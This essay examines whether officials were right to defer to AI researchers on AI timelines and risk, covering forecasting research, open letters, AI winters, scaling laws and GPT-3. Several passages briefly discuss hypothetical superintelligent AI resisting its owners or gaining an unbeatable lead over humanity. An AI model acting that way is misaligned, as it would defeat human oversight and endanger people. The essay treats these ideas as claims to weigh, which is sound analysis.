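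Goldman thought track records might be the best test of which experts to trust. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people in 2000 could work out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about eclipses. In 2016 this test could not separate Ng from Bostrom, because neither had a long list of dated predictions about AI that had come due, although the AI profession as a whole did, and its record was bad.

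### Building AI and forecasting it

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it, so expertise is specific to a subject. Ng could say with authority what a translation program did in 2015 and why it failed. Whether someone would find a better method by 2050 is a question about the future of research, and whether people could control the result is a separate question.

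In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes the risk is severe, calls AI developers the "wrong experts" on safety. He compares them to a cement expert who is asked where a building's emergency exits should go. The comparison is too harsh, because knowing how a learning system works helps a person judge whether anyone can control it, while cement has little to do with exits. Field's survey suggests a milder version of his point. Every respondent knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, but a third had never heard of the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue what people want) or knew only the name. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others.

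Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, explain why skill at building AI does not carry over to forecasting it. They draw on psychological research showing that experts judge best when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they quickly find out whether they were right. A programmer gets such feedback many times a day, while someone who predicts human-level AI for 2050 gets none for decades. Armstrong and Sotala found that AI forecasting clearly met only one of the full list of favorable conditions, which was that people expect some errors.

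They also distinguished progress by "grind" from progress by "insight." Managers can estimate how long a large but familiar project will take, but nobody can estimate when someone will find a missing idea. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when a famous problem will be solved. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved when they wrote. Ng said that human-level AI needed significantly different ideas, and Brooks said that scientists had to discover how each missing ability worked. If Ng and Brooks were right, general AI depended on insight, and the skeptics had no basis for saying it was centuries away.

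Brooks had relied on the paper's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. The paper's data require more careful interpretation. Gaps of 50 years between experts' predictions were common, and the 15 predictions that had already failed had about the same time horizon as the rest.

That finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, with "expert authority" as one of the methods. Some people, including Brooks, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

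| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |

Futurists were much more likely than mainstream AI researchers to predict human-level AI within 10 to 25 years. An official who thought practitioners were more cautious than futurists was therefore right, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse." But being more cautious didn't make the practitioners' forecasts more accurate, and the most cautious people were those in the last row, who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. Grace published the correction on May 17, 2016, a week before the first White House workshop.

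Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. In his 2005 book he reported that on the whole they did little better than chance, and that those who explained everything by one big idea did worst. Tetlock studied politics rather than technology, but AI forecasters had even less to learn from than political experts, who at least find out who won the election. Drawing on his work, Armstrong and Sotala suggested giving more weight to forecasters who stay close to the evidence and don't hold rigidly to a theory. They also looked for a good record and clear, checkable predictions. Unlike his forecast of a "few hundred years," Brooks's claim that no program understood a page of code as well as a beginning student would do well by these criteria.

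Philosophers and physicists are not necessarily better forecasters than AI practitioners. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that chief executives and physicists are generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else, however brilliant they are in their own field. The officials who discounted Musk and Hawking as authorities were therefore right. Armstrong and Sotala recommended that non-experts' arguments be judged as if they had no author, by asking whether they would seem any better or worse coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury. Officials who read Bostrom this way would not have held his profession against him or given him credit for his Oxford chair.

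### The practitioners who were worried

The divide between calm practitioners and frightened outsiders was only partly real, because some prominent practitioners were also worried. The January 2015 open letter, which people often cite as proof of that worry, is weaker evidence than they suppose.

Galef (2015) announced the open letter on January 11 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The signatories that day included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, among them AAAI's president, Thomas Dietterich, and all three founders of DeepMind (CSER, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). More than 8,000 people eventually signed, and AAAI's magazine printed the letter that December under the names of Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015).

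The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), never mentions superintelligence or extinction. Signatories agreed that research on making AI robust and beneficial was "both important and timely," and that researchers could pursue concrete directions today. They did not have to believe that superintelligence was possible, let alone near or dangerous, and they did not call for regulation or a pause. LeCun and Etzioni signed, as did Michael Wooldridge and Toby Walsh, whom the Lords later cited to support their view that the real risks were mundane. The press was less careful. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control," a phrase that does not appear in it.

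Researchers who signed the letter agreed that useful safety work could start right away, so they could not consistently say that all AI safety research was premature. They could still say this about research on superintelligence, and signing did not require them to take a position on that.

Alexander's list, from May 2015, is better evidence of worry because he chose people by what they had said. He admitted only leading professors and well-respected industry scientists who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or the near-term arrival of superhuman machines. He found ten living researchers, and added Turing and Good. Besides Russell, they included:

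- Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought its risks would start to matter in practice after that
- Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward), who warned that "superintelligent slaves" would become "superintelligent adversaries"
- David McAllester, an AAAI fellow, who said that machines able to redesign themselves would pose an "incredibly dangerous scenario"

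McAllester's name is the most surprising, because he had chaired the subgroup on long-term control in AAAI's 2009 study, which reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. An official who read only that report would not have expected to see his name here.

Alexander's list includes some people who weren't really worried, because he accepted belief in either extreme risk or early arrival. One was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to machines as humanity's heirs. Ten names from a field of thousands can't show how common the concern was, but they are enough to refute the claim that no real AI researcher shared it. Russell added that senior colleagues who had never shown concern in public were privately taking the issue seriously. If so, the public debate understated the worry, but Russell is the only source for this.

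One of Alexander's readers argued that people who believe in thinking machines are more likely to go into AI, just as people who hope for life on Mars may be more likely to go into astrophysics, so it is no surprise that some AI researchers believe in superintelligence. Alexander answered that dismissing insiders as biased and outsiders as ignorant leaves no one to trust. Another reader objected that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically correct, but it doesn't help the skeptics, because they were insiders too.

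Alexander thought the two camps were closer than they looked in the newspapers. LeCun, the most vocal skeptic, had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. Horvitz had said that even a small chance justified some time and effort. Alexander concluded that the dispute was mainly about when to start preparing. He may have been too generous, since he also admitted that he had seen less evidence than he would like that most AI researchers with opinions on the risk knew the technical work or understood that events might move too fast for late preparations to work. Still, LeCun would have told any official who asked that someone should be working on the problem.

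### Honest doubt and its uses

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, warned that companies or others could use skepticism about superintelligence as a political tool. He called skepticism politicized when people voice it in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. He drew the comparison with the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted doubt about the science linking smoking to cancer to keep governments from regulating cigarettes. Fossil-fuel interests later did the same with acid rain and climate change.

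Baum saw several reasons why the tactic might work even better for AI. Large companies might build superintelligence and would have profits to defend. They would not need to invent doubt, because many respected scientists were already skeptical. Nobody could settle the question by experiment, since the experiment might itself cause the catastrophe. The scientists who knew the technology best were also building it, which Baum compared to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Baum noted that expressing concern could serve the same purpose, if a company did it to look responsible and avoid outside rules.

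Baum saw only hints of this, such as skeptical remarks by the heads of Facebook and Google's parent company. The skeptics had run no advertising campaigns and mostly argued civilly, and Etzioni had apologized for his one personal attack on Bostrom. Baum took no side on whether the skeptics were right.

Yampolskiy went much further three years later and compared AI researchers with tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. He also defined risk skeptics as people who doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community." But people mostly join that community because they think the risk is real, so their agreement shows very little. Baum admitted that the comparison with climate change also has a weakness. Climate forecasts rest on physics that a student can demonstrate in a laboratory, while forecasts about superintelligence have no comparable basis. In 2016, a person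 could doubt the superintelligence forecasts without denying any established science.

Good evidence suggests that the skeptics were sincere. The AAAI fellows answered Etzioni's poll anonymously, so expressing doubts about superintelligence could not help their reputations. Brooks based much of his case on how little his own Roomba understood, a limitation that a company founder would not normally emphasize when promoting a product. The view was also common among people with no company to protect. Even after ChatGPT, 42 percent of Field's respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77 percent of the same group said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19 percent agreed with both statements.

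Baum warned mainly about how other people might use the skeptics' words. The skeptics' sincerity defends them against accusations of bad faith, but it does not remove that risk, because an honest opinion is more useful to a lobbyist than a paid one. In 2016, business groups that opposed regulation were already dismissing rogue AI in their responses to the White House. AAAI had expressed doubts while also calling for safety research, and anyone could repeat the doubts and leave out the call for research.

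## How did fear of another AI winter shape the advice?

Baum worried about people who might exploit the researchers' doubts. Many researchers worried about another AI winter, a period in which disappointment reduces funding for AI and interest in it. Governments had lost faith in AI before, and might do so again if the public expected too much of the technology or became too frightened of it.

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers and think tanks gave officials two warnings that are easy to confuse: that inflated promises lead to disappointment and cuts, and that inflated fears lead to hostile regulation or lost support. Past AI winters are fairly good evidence that broken promises cost researchers money, but almost no evidence that fear does.

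### Machine translation and the Lighthill report

In October 2014, Wikipedia's article *AI winter* listed two major winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, and several smaller episodes going back to 1966. The people who advised officials two years later probably had a similar history in mind. Historians have since questioned much of that history.

The 1966 episode was about machine translation. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had sponsored a scientific panel, ALPAC, to assess its progress. The panel's report was damning, and American funding for the subject dried up, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023).

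In Britain, quarrels among AI researchers at Edinburgh and Sussex led the Science Research Council, which funded university science, to ask Sir James Lighthill for a review. Lighthill was an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI. He worked on the review for 39 days and charged £491.40, according to *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020). The people he consulted included I. J. Good, who had proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion.

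The *Lighthill Report* (1973) supported work on automation and on computer models of the brain and mind, but was highly critical of basic research on robots and language. One of Lighthill's objections was the "combinatorial explosion." A program with ten options at every step must search 10 billion sequences to look ten steps ahead, and a computer ten times as fast lets it look only one step further. Lighthill also doubted, correctly, that anyone would achieve general-purpose AI in the twentieth century, and he thought it might never be achieved.

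A later introduction to the Lighthill report describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" in British universities and at the funding council, lasting almost a decade. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, however, thought it unclear whether the report had reduced funding at all, and Haigh is also unsure that it set off a wider collapse. The council may have wanted a critical report from the start. Agar found that it gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as quite strong. According to Haigh, the council intended the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh.

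### American defense money in the 1970s

Most American AI money came from one defense agency, ARPA, which became DARPA in the 1970s. In 1971 it committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand continuous speech. It hoped to continue for another five years, but its managers ended the work after the first five. One of the programs, HARPY, may have exceeded the original goals, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Nobody had settled in advance how to test the programs, so researchers and managers could not agree on whether the programs had succeeded. The leading commercial speech software of the late 1990s came directly out of this supposedly failed project.

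Congress had also told the Defense Department to support only research with a clear military use. The National Research Council dates this to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, while Haigh dates it to a 1973 law. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, and asked for more reports and more tangible results. But according to the National Research Council, DARPA's funding for Stanford University, MIT and Carnegie Mellon did not "even diminish much."

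Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), doubled between 1969 and 1973, when Lighthill's report came out, and then almost tripled to 3,500 by mid-1978. This is not direct evidence about funding, since people can join a society without having a grant, but it does suggest that the cuts fell on a few famous laboratories, whose members later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs.

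### The expert-systems bust

Nobody disputes that there was an AI winter in the late 1980s. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that do a narrow job, such as diagnosing blood infections, by applying rules taken from interviews with specialists. The computer maker DEC used one to configure customers' orders, and claimed that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

Governments also invested after Japan announced an ambitious computing project. Britain's Alvey Programme, which covered AI and other computing research, had £350 million over four years, £200 million of it from the government. DARPA committed $1 billion over a planned ten years to its Strategic Computing Program, whose goals included a self-driving army vehicle.

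At the main American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale spoke of "deep unease" that high expectations would end in disaster. In his worst case, the vehicles would not drive, the start-ups would fail, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter," after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), also by Haigh, concludes that events went much as McDermott had described.

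Companies that had bought expert systems to reduce their need for experts had to hire new ones to maintain the systems. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. Cheaper workstations destroyed the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the programming language AI researchers favored. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* quotes a Wall Street Journal headline from July 1990 about "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the AI industry.

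It is less clear when federal money fell. According to the Lords, DARPA cut its AI funding by a third between 1987 and 1989. But National Research Council figures show that total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. DARPA's part rose from about $180 million to $187 million in 1988. If both accounts are right, DARPA must have cut its AI funding by more than a third in 1989 alone. Quite possibly the two accounts cover different programs. In Britain, the government's next effort was a scheme to interest businesses in neural networks, which began in 1993 with £5.75 million over six years.

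### How the warnings reached officials

In 2016, Sven Koenig wrote to the White House for SIGAI, SIGART's successor, that there seemed to be "waves of exaggerated optimism and pessimism" about what AI could do, and that both were harmful. He complained that the media featured "celebrity non-experts" and that parts of the public had come to fear superhuman machines. MIRI excerpted the response.

But the only harm Koenig explained begins with too much faith in AI. People use a system where they shouldn't, it fails or causes harm, and the disappointment produces a backlash against research. He gave no example of pessimism causing harm. People who fear superintelligence also think AI could become capable enough to overpower humanity, so they are not pessimistic about what it can do.

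*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the AI100 report of September 2016, warned officials that if society approached AI "primarily with fear and suspicion," the resulting missteps would slow its development or "drive it underground," and so impede work on making it safe and reliable. This is a better argument than one about lost grants, since even people terrified of superintelligence want safety research to continue. But the report gave no example of this happening, and the people most worried about superintelligence were asking governments to pay for more research.

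The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, placed the most emphasis on the harm that fear of AI could do. Its stated mission is to promote policies that accelerate innovation. Its president, Robert Atkinson, appeared with Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI at a 2015 event, which ITIF summarized in *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be happening, but warned that "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or create a backlash that would halt progress. The panelists' estimates of when superhuman machines would arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years away, but they generally agreed that researchers should study how to prevent unintended consequences.

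Atkinson was less conciliatory a year later, in June 2016, while the White House was holding its workshops. *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths* (Atkinson, 2016) argued that there was "a real risk that policymakers will seek to retard" AI's progress because critics such as Musk were demonizing it. The report listed extermination by smart machines as the last of five myths and quoted Brooks against it. Brooks had also given Atkinson comments on the report, so an official who read both men was not getting two independent opinions.

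Atkinson wanted governments to follow an "innovation principle," under which they would assume that AI would be fundamentally good and deal with risks "if and when they arise." This works for mistakes that people can notice and correct, which covers most mistakes in most technologies, but not for a mistake that nobody survives, and Bostrom claimed that AI could lead to one. Atkinson replied that people would never build human-level machines unless they were largely safe, which assumes that the builders can tell whether they are. Like nearly everybody else who advised the White House, he also asked for more research on making AI safer.

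The Lords distinguished the two warnings more clearly than the others did. In their 2018 history of the field, they wrote that AI had gone through "boom and bust cycles" because researchers could not deliver on their promises quickly enough. They expected investment to last this time because companies were already selling products that used AI. But they thought the excitement was unlikely to continue indefinitely, and they advised caution.

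Elsewhere, the Lords reported researchers' concern that AI might face the kind of hostility that genetically modified crops had. According to the Lords, the companies behind those crops had struggled to explain how ordinary consumers would benefit, and people decided that large corporations would benefit most. So even in the researchers' example, exaggerated fear was only part of the trouble. As a remedy, the Lords proposed that businesses pass on AI's benefits through better and cheaper services.

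Some witnesses told the Lords that researchers were to blame for public confusion. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič said that scientists often exaggerated AI's potential to win prestigious grants. David Spiegelhalter, the president of the Royal Statistical Society, complained of "utter puff" in the media but said researchers were ultimately responsible for being clear.

### What a winter is evidence of

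Past AI winters are relevant to the skeptics' claim that general AI was far off. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human job in an organization in much less than 25 years. By 2016, enough such forecasts had failed that officials had reason to discount new ones, as the White House did in its footnote on past over-optimism.

This evidence has limits. Garvy (2018) writes in *Broken Promises* that AI's booms "have always been followed by busts," but the essay covers only two booms, between 1956 and 1996. Funding cuts are also a poor measure of what a technology can do, because they depend on what researchers had promised. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle, but work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became an important basis for later self-driving vehicles. An official could reasonably conclude from the winters that general AI would arrive later than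 enthusiasts said, but not that it would take centuries.

The damage that alarm might do to funding is not evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous. If talk of extinction cost AI researchers a tenth of their grants, they would lose that money whether or not the danger was real.

Lost funding matters to officials' decisions, but how bad it is depends partly on whether superintelligence is dangerous, because if it is, the delay leaves more time to prepare. Atkinson warned that slower AI would mean lost income growth and slower progress in health care. He counted no benefits from the delay because he had already classed the danger as a myth.

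The researchers who gave these warnings had an interest in AI funding, which is a good reason to check what they said but doesn't show that they were wrong. McDermott, an AI professor, had as much to lose from a collapse in funding as most of his audience, and his warning came true within about five years. People whose field has been through a collapse may well know more than outsiders about how one starts.

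The same interest can tempt researchers to promise too much when they apply for grants and to play down the dangers when the public is nervous. An official should therefore have been suspicious of both kinds of confident statement and looked for the reasons behind them. There were good reasons for the warning about promises, but SIGAI, AI100 and ITIF offered hardly any for the warning about fear.

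### Did fear of AI ever cause a winter?

None of the known winters began with fear of AI. ALPAC's report raised doubts about whether machine translation was feasible. Agar traces Lighthill's criticism to his career-long principle that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. In the late 1980s, customers and generals found that AI products cost too much or did not work.

Congress acted around 1970 out of fear that the military had too much power over universities, not out of fear of AI. Frightening stories about AI were already popular by then. *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which featured the murderous computer HAL and had the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as an adviser, came out in 1968. The field's membership grew rapidly over the next ten years.

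Fear sometimes increased funding for AI. In the early 1980s the Stanford professor Edward Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing unless the government invested massively in expert systems. Haigh calls his campaign "hugely successful" and credits fear of Japan with securing public funding. Officials who fear a rival's AI may well spend more on their own.

IBM might be an exception. It supported some of the earliest AI research, but an internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for the field, and the company's interest declined. The National Research Council does not give the reason, so this case is inconclusive.

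Fear might still cause an AI winter, even though it has not caused one before. There have been very few winters, and nobody as famous as Hawking or Musk had warned the public about AI and extinction before 2014. Genetically modified crops show that public hostility can hold back a technology. But Russell blamed the nuclear industry's troubles on disasters such as Chernobyl, which suggests that accidents do more damage than warnings. If AI is similar, spending on safety is one of the better ways to protect the rest of the field's budget.

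### Investment since 2016

The decade after 2016 is a better test of the warning about fear, because prominent people kept talking about extinction and some governments began to take the subject seriously. Investors put far more money into AI than before. Dario Amodei, who spoke at the White House's 2016 safety workshop, is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which alone has raised many billions of dollars. That is far more than the $274 million the US government spent on AI research in 1988, even after adjusting for inflation.

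Fear clearly did not stop investment in AI. Investment might have been higher without the warnings, but probably not by much. A more serious objection is that the field no longer depends on the people ITIF and AI100 were trying to reassure. Frightened officials can still regulate AI, but they can't easily cut off its funding. In the 1960s a few laboratories relied on one defense agency, so a handful of officials could do great damage by changing their minds. In 2018 the Lords wrote that the private sector had taken over from governments and universities as the main force in AI research.

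Broken promises had not caused another winter by December 2026 either. The Lords expected investment to last because companies were selling real products, and that reasoning has held up well. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each had annual revenues in the billions of dollars. Expert systems never had customers on anything like that scale. Large revenues do not rule out a bust, however, because investors who have paid for very fast growth can be disappointed if it slows, even if it remains fast.

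## Was deference reasonable on the evidence before 2023?

Deference means adopting a belief because an expert holds it, without judging the argument oneself. It should be judged by the evidence officials had at the time, and nobody in government in 2016 could have known how much money investors would put into AI or what that money would produce. The evidence changed a great deal between the White House report of October 2016 and the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Deferring to AI researchers on when general AI would arrive was reasonable in 2016 and became riskier after that. Officials never really deferred to researchers on danger, because they treated an answer about when general AI would arrive as an answer about whether it would cause harm.

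The skeptics' best technical evidence for a distant date was that AI systems did not generalize. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the AI100 panel wrote that each application "requires years of focused research." In a footnote to its report for the White House, the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) added that the apparent need for specific methods had made it infeasible to turn any one narrow solution into general intelligence. People do thousands of different things, so if every new task takes years of work, a machine that can do all of them must be a very long way off. The argument therefore depends on the claim that each task takes years.

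### Image recognition and Go in 2016

The AI100 panel itself described the spread of deep learning in a chapter that AI100's *AI Research Trends (Annotated)* (2021) reprints. Until a few years before 2016, researchers had mostly classified images with an older statistical technique, the support vector machine. Deep learning replaced it, and computers outperformed people on some narrow visual tasks for the first time. Deep learning was also making inroads into speech and language and had revived reinforcement learning.

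Engineers still had to collect labeled examples and train a separate network for each new use, so the panel was right about finished products. But more and more of the underlying research served many products at once. The NSTC described machine learning as "a more general approach to finding solutions for many different problems," which is hard to reconcile with its footnote.

The Go victory of March 2016 was a bigger surprise. AlphaGo started from a database of expert human games and then improved by playing many games against itself. According to CNA, a research organization that advises the US military, most AI experts had thought such a win was another 15 to 20 years away. That was a large error about a task central to their own field. Still, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practice against itself and always learn whether it won. Hardly any office job is like that.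 The second AI100 panel later wrote in *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* that the method that produced the Go player was general, "but the Go player was not."

In October 2016, an official could see very good specialized systems but no general one. The specialized systems were also brittle. The NSTC noted that people could make images that looked like random noise but that a trained network would confidently label as a particular object. All this supported the view that general AI was not close. But experts had recently expected progress in both image recognition and Go to take longer than it did, so general AI might also arrive earlier than they predicted.

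### Scaling laws and GPT-3 in 2020

Language was the first area where the claim about years of work proved wrong. A language model is a network that takes a passage and estimates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability it gives to the word that came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Researchers measure the model's errors with a number called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

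Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many such models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, text or computation. If a model has enough data and a suitable size, its loss L depends on the computation C that goes into training:

L(C) = (k / C)^0.05

Here k is a constant that the researchers fitted to their data. Doubling the computation multiplies the loss by 2^–0.05, or about 0.97, so each doubling removes around 3 percent of the loss. To halve the loss, a laboratory needs 20 doublings, or about a million times as much computation. The improvement was very small for so much computation, but it was predictable, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend weakening at the largest sizes they tried. The network's exact shape had little effect on the loss.

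Ng and Brooks had said that general AI needed missing ideas, which nobody can discover on schedule. The scaling laws suggested that some of the progress could be bought with more computing power. This did not prove Ng and Brooks wrong, because a lower loss is not the same as more general ability, and nobody could tell from the curve what a model would be able to do at a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that the curve must eventually flatten. A later textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats such curves as local fits whose slopes differ between settings, and a careful reader could have been just as cautious in 2020.

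In their 2021 report for AI100, Littman and colleagues cited OpenAI's calculation that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. At that rate, a millionfold increase, which is about 20 doublings, would take just under six years. If computation doubled only every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, it would take 40. The panel thought that models could not keep growing so fast. That may have been right, but it depended largely on how much companies would spend, which AI researchers had no special skill at predicting.

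In May 2020, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times larger than any in the scaling study. Researchers usually took a trained language model and trained it again for each task, on thousands of labeled examples or more. Brown's team instead kept GPT-3's parameters fixed and set each task by writing an instruction, sometimes adding examples (typically 10 to 100), and letting the model continue the text. For translation, they would supply some English sentences with their French versions, then an English sentence without one.

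On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3 percent right with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with several. The last score was a record for systems that could not look up answers, including those trained specially for the test. The same network translated text, added three-digit numbers, unscrambled words, used a new word correctly after seeing one definition, and wrote news articles that people had difficulty telling from human ones. Examples helped larger models more than smaller ones.

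For many language tasks, then, a paragraph of instructions could now do what had once taken years of research. But GPT-3 did poorly on some reading-comprehension tests and at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it could not do physical tasks such as driving a car or folding a shirt. Some test questions may have been in its training text, though Brown and colleagues checked and found little effect on most scores. They also left open whether the model learned a new task from the examples or recognized one it had seen in training. That should have mattered to an official, because a model that only recognizes familiar tasks is less general than it looks.

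In 2016 the White House asked researchers what would signal that general AI was approaching. Their answers included a single method that could replace several, and a system that could apply what it learned on one task to another. In 2020 GPT-3 partly met both conditions, though only within text, so an official who still had the list had good reason to consult the experts again. Yet an analysis by CNA (2020) described general AI as "at best, decades off" and possibly unattainable. That timeline fairly reflected majority opinion, but the analysis also held that AI performed well only on well-defined, focused tasks, a claim that GPT-3 made out of date within the year.

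### Many tasks by the end of 2022

In September 2021, the second AI100 panel judged that transformers, the network design behind GPT-3, were a promising tool for building more general AI. The same design worked on text, images and the structures of proteins. The panel also thought AI remained very far from human ability in common sense, understanding causes and drawing analogies. One member, Terah Lyons, had been executive secretary of the White House subcommittee in 2016, so at least one former official had helped report that the outlook for general AI was changing.

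Researchers then found abilities in models that they had not known were there. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since updated), a textbook, describes two results from 2022. Large models could solve mathematical and commonsense problems that require several steps when the examples in the input showed the reasoning as well as the answer. They could even do this with decent accuracy and no examples if the input ended with "Let's think step by step." Researchers got this improvement without retraining the models. A specialist who tested a model and reported that it could not reason might therefore have been wrong about that model, let alone the next one.

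Christopher Manning, a leading Stanford researcher on language and not a futurist, wrote in 2022 that large language models showed "the first inklings of a more general form of artificial intelligence." ChatGPT added little to the published research, but it let anyone ask for an essay, a recipe or computer code and judge the answer. Officials no longer needed specialists to tell them whether one program could do many different tasks, because they could test it themselves in ten minutes.

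By then models could do many kinds of short written tasks passably, though they also made things up. The claim about years of work was therefore plainly wrong for those tasks, at least at that standard, but still roughly right for robots.

The date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance had barely moved since 2016. The early end of their forecasts was more useful. In an article on the later surveys, Grace and colleagues report that the 2022 respondents, who answered months before ChatGPT came out, gave a combined forecast of a 10 percent chance by 2029, only seven years away. They also cite a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, that gave a 50 percent chance by 2040.

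### The case for deference

Officials hear many alarming claims about technology and can check few of them. Suppose an official hears ten in a career, and specialists dismiss all ten and are right about nine. An official who always follows the specialists will be right nine times, and one who follows the most persuasive speaker will probably do worse. Governments can't pay for protection against everything, so they need some rule, and following the specialists is a decent one. Its weakness is that it treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the tenth claim was about extinction, the harm from wrongly dismissing it would outweigh the benefit of being right about the other nine.

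There were also reasons to think AI researchers had some skill at predicting dates. Grace and colleagues acknowledged in their first paper that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but noted that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar power had been impressively regular. Averaging many people's forecasts also tends to cancel out errors.

Officials also heard much the same dates from people worried about superintelligence as from skeptics, so an official who wrote "decades" was repeating what both camps had found. Muehlhauser, who wanted people to worry more, reported in a December 2014 article for the World Economic Forum that leading AI scientists strongly expected human-level AI this century but found it very hard to say when. Toby Walsh, whom the Lords cited for the view that superintelligence was a distraction, ran a survey in 2017. According to Grace and colleagues,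 the median AI expert in it gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061, and the median roboticist by 2065.

Officials also had reason to be cautious about accepting that the danger was real, because nobody had tested the argument for it. No machine of the time was capable enough to resist its owners, so no experiment could show whether such a machine would. An argument with several steps also fails if any step fails. Bostrom's case has four main premises, from the possibility of superintelligence to its gaining an unbeatable lead. If an official gives each premise an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. Doubting every step this much greatly lowers the probability, but still leaves it well above zero and roughly equal to what AI researchers themselves estimated.

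Russell quotes another reason to relax, from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who expected the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with serious risks from AI. Russell answered that a culture of safety, when it works, consists of people pointing out how things could fail and finding ways to prevent it. That seems right, so officials who relied on Pinker's argument needed somebody to be doing that work. According to State of AI (2021), an annual review of the field, fewer than 50 people were working full-time on AI safety at the major laboratories in 2021.

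### The case against

Deference works best when experts agree, and on this subject they did not. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave even odds of human-level AI within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave even odds within 74 years. Neither seniority nor citations predicted a researcher's answer. An official in Washington who consulted American researchers would probably have heard a much later date than one who asked the whole field, and there is no obvious reason to think the Americans knew better. The NSTC had also reported that 80 percent of the researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey expected human-level AI to arrive eventually. The disagreement over timing was too large to justify planning around a single date, though it did not show which researchers to believe.

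A late date also does not make a risk small. Officials can use it to judge how long they have to prepare, but not how bad the outcome would be or how likely it is once the technology exists. Russell and Dafoe made this point about Etzioni's poll within weeks of the White House report. Three years later, Russell complained that skeptics still had not explained why superintelligent systems would necessarily stay under human control. The skeptics' reassurance about danger was therefore as untested as Bostrom's alarm, and an official who discounted either for lack of evidence should have discounted both.

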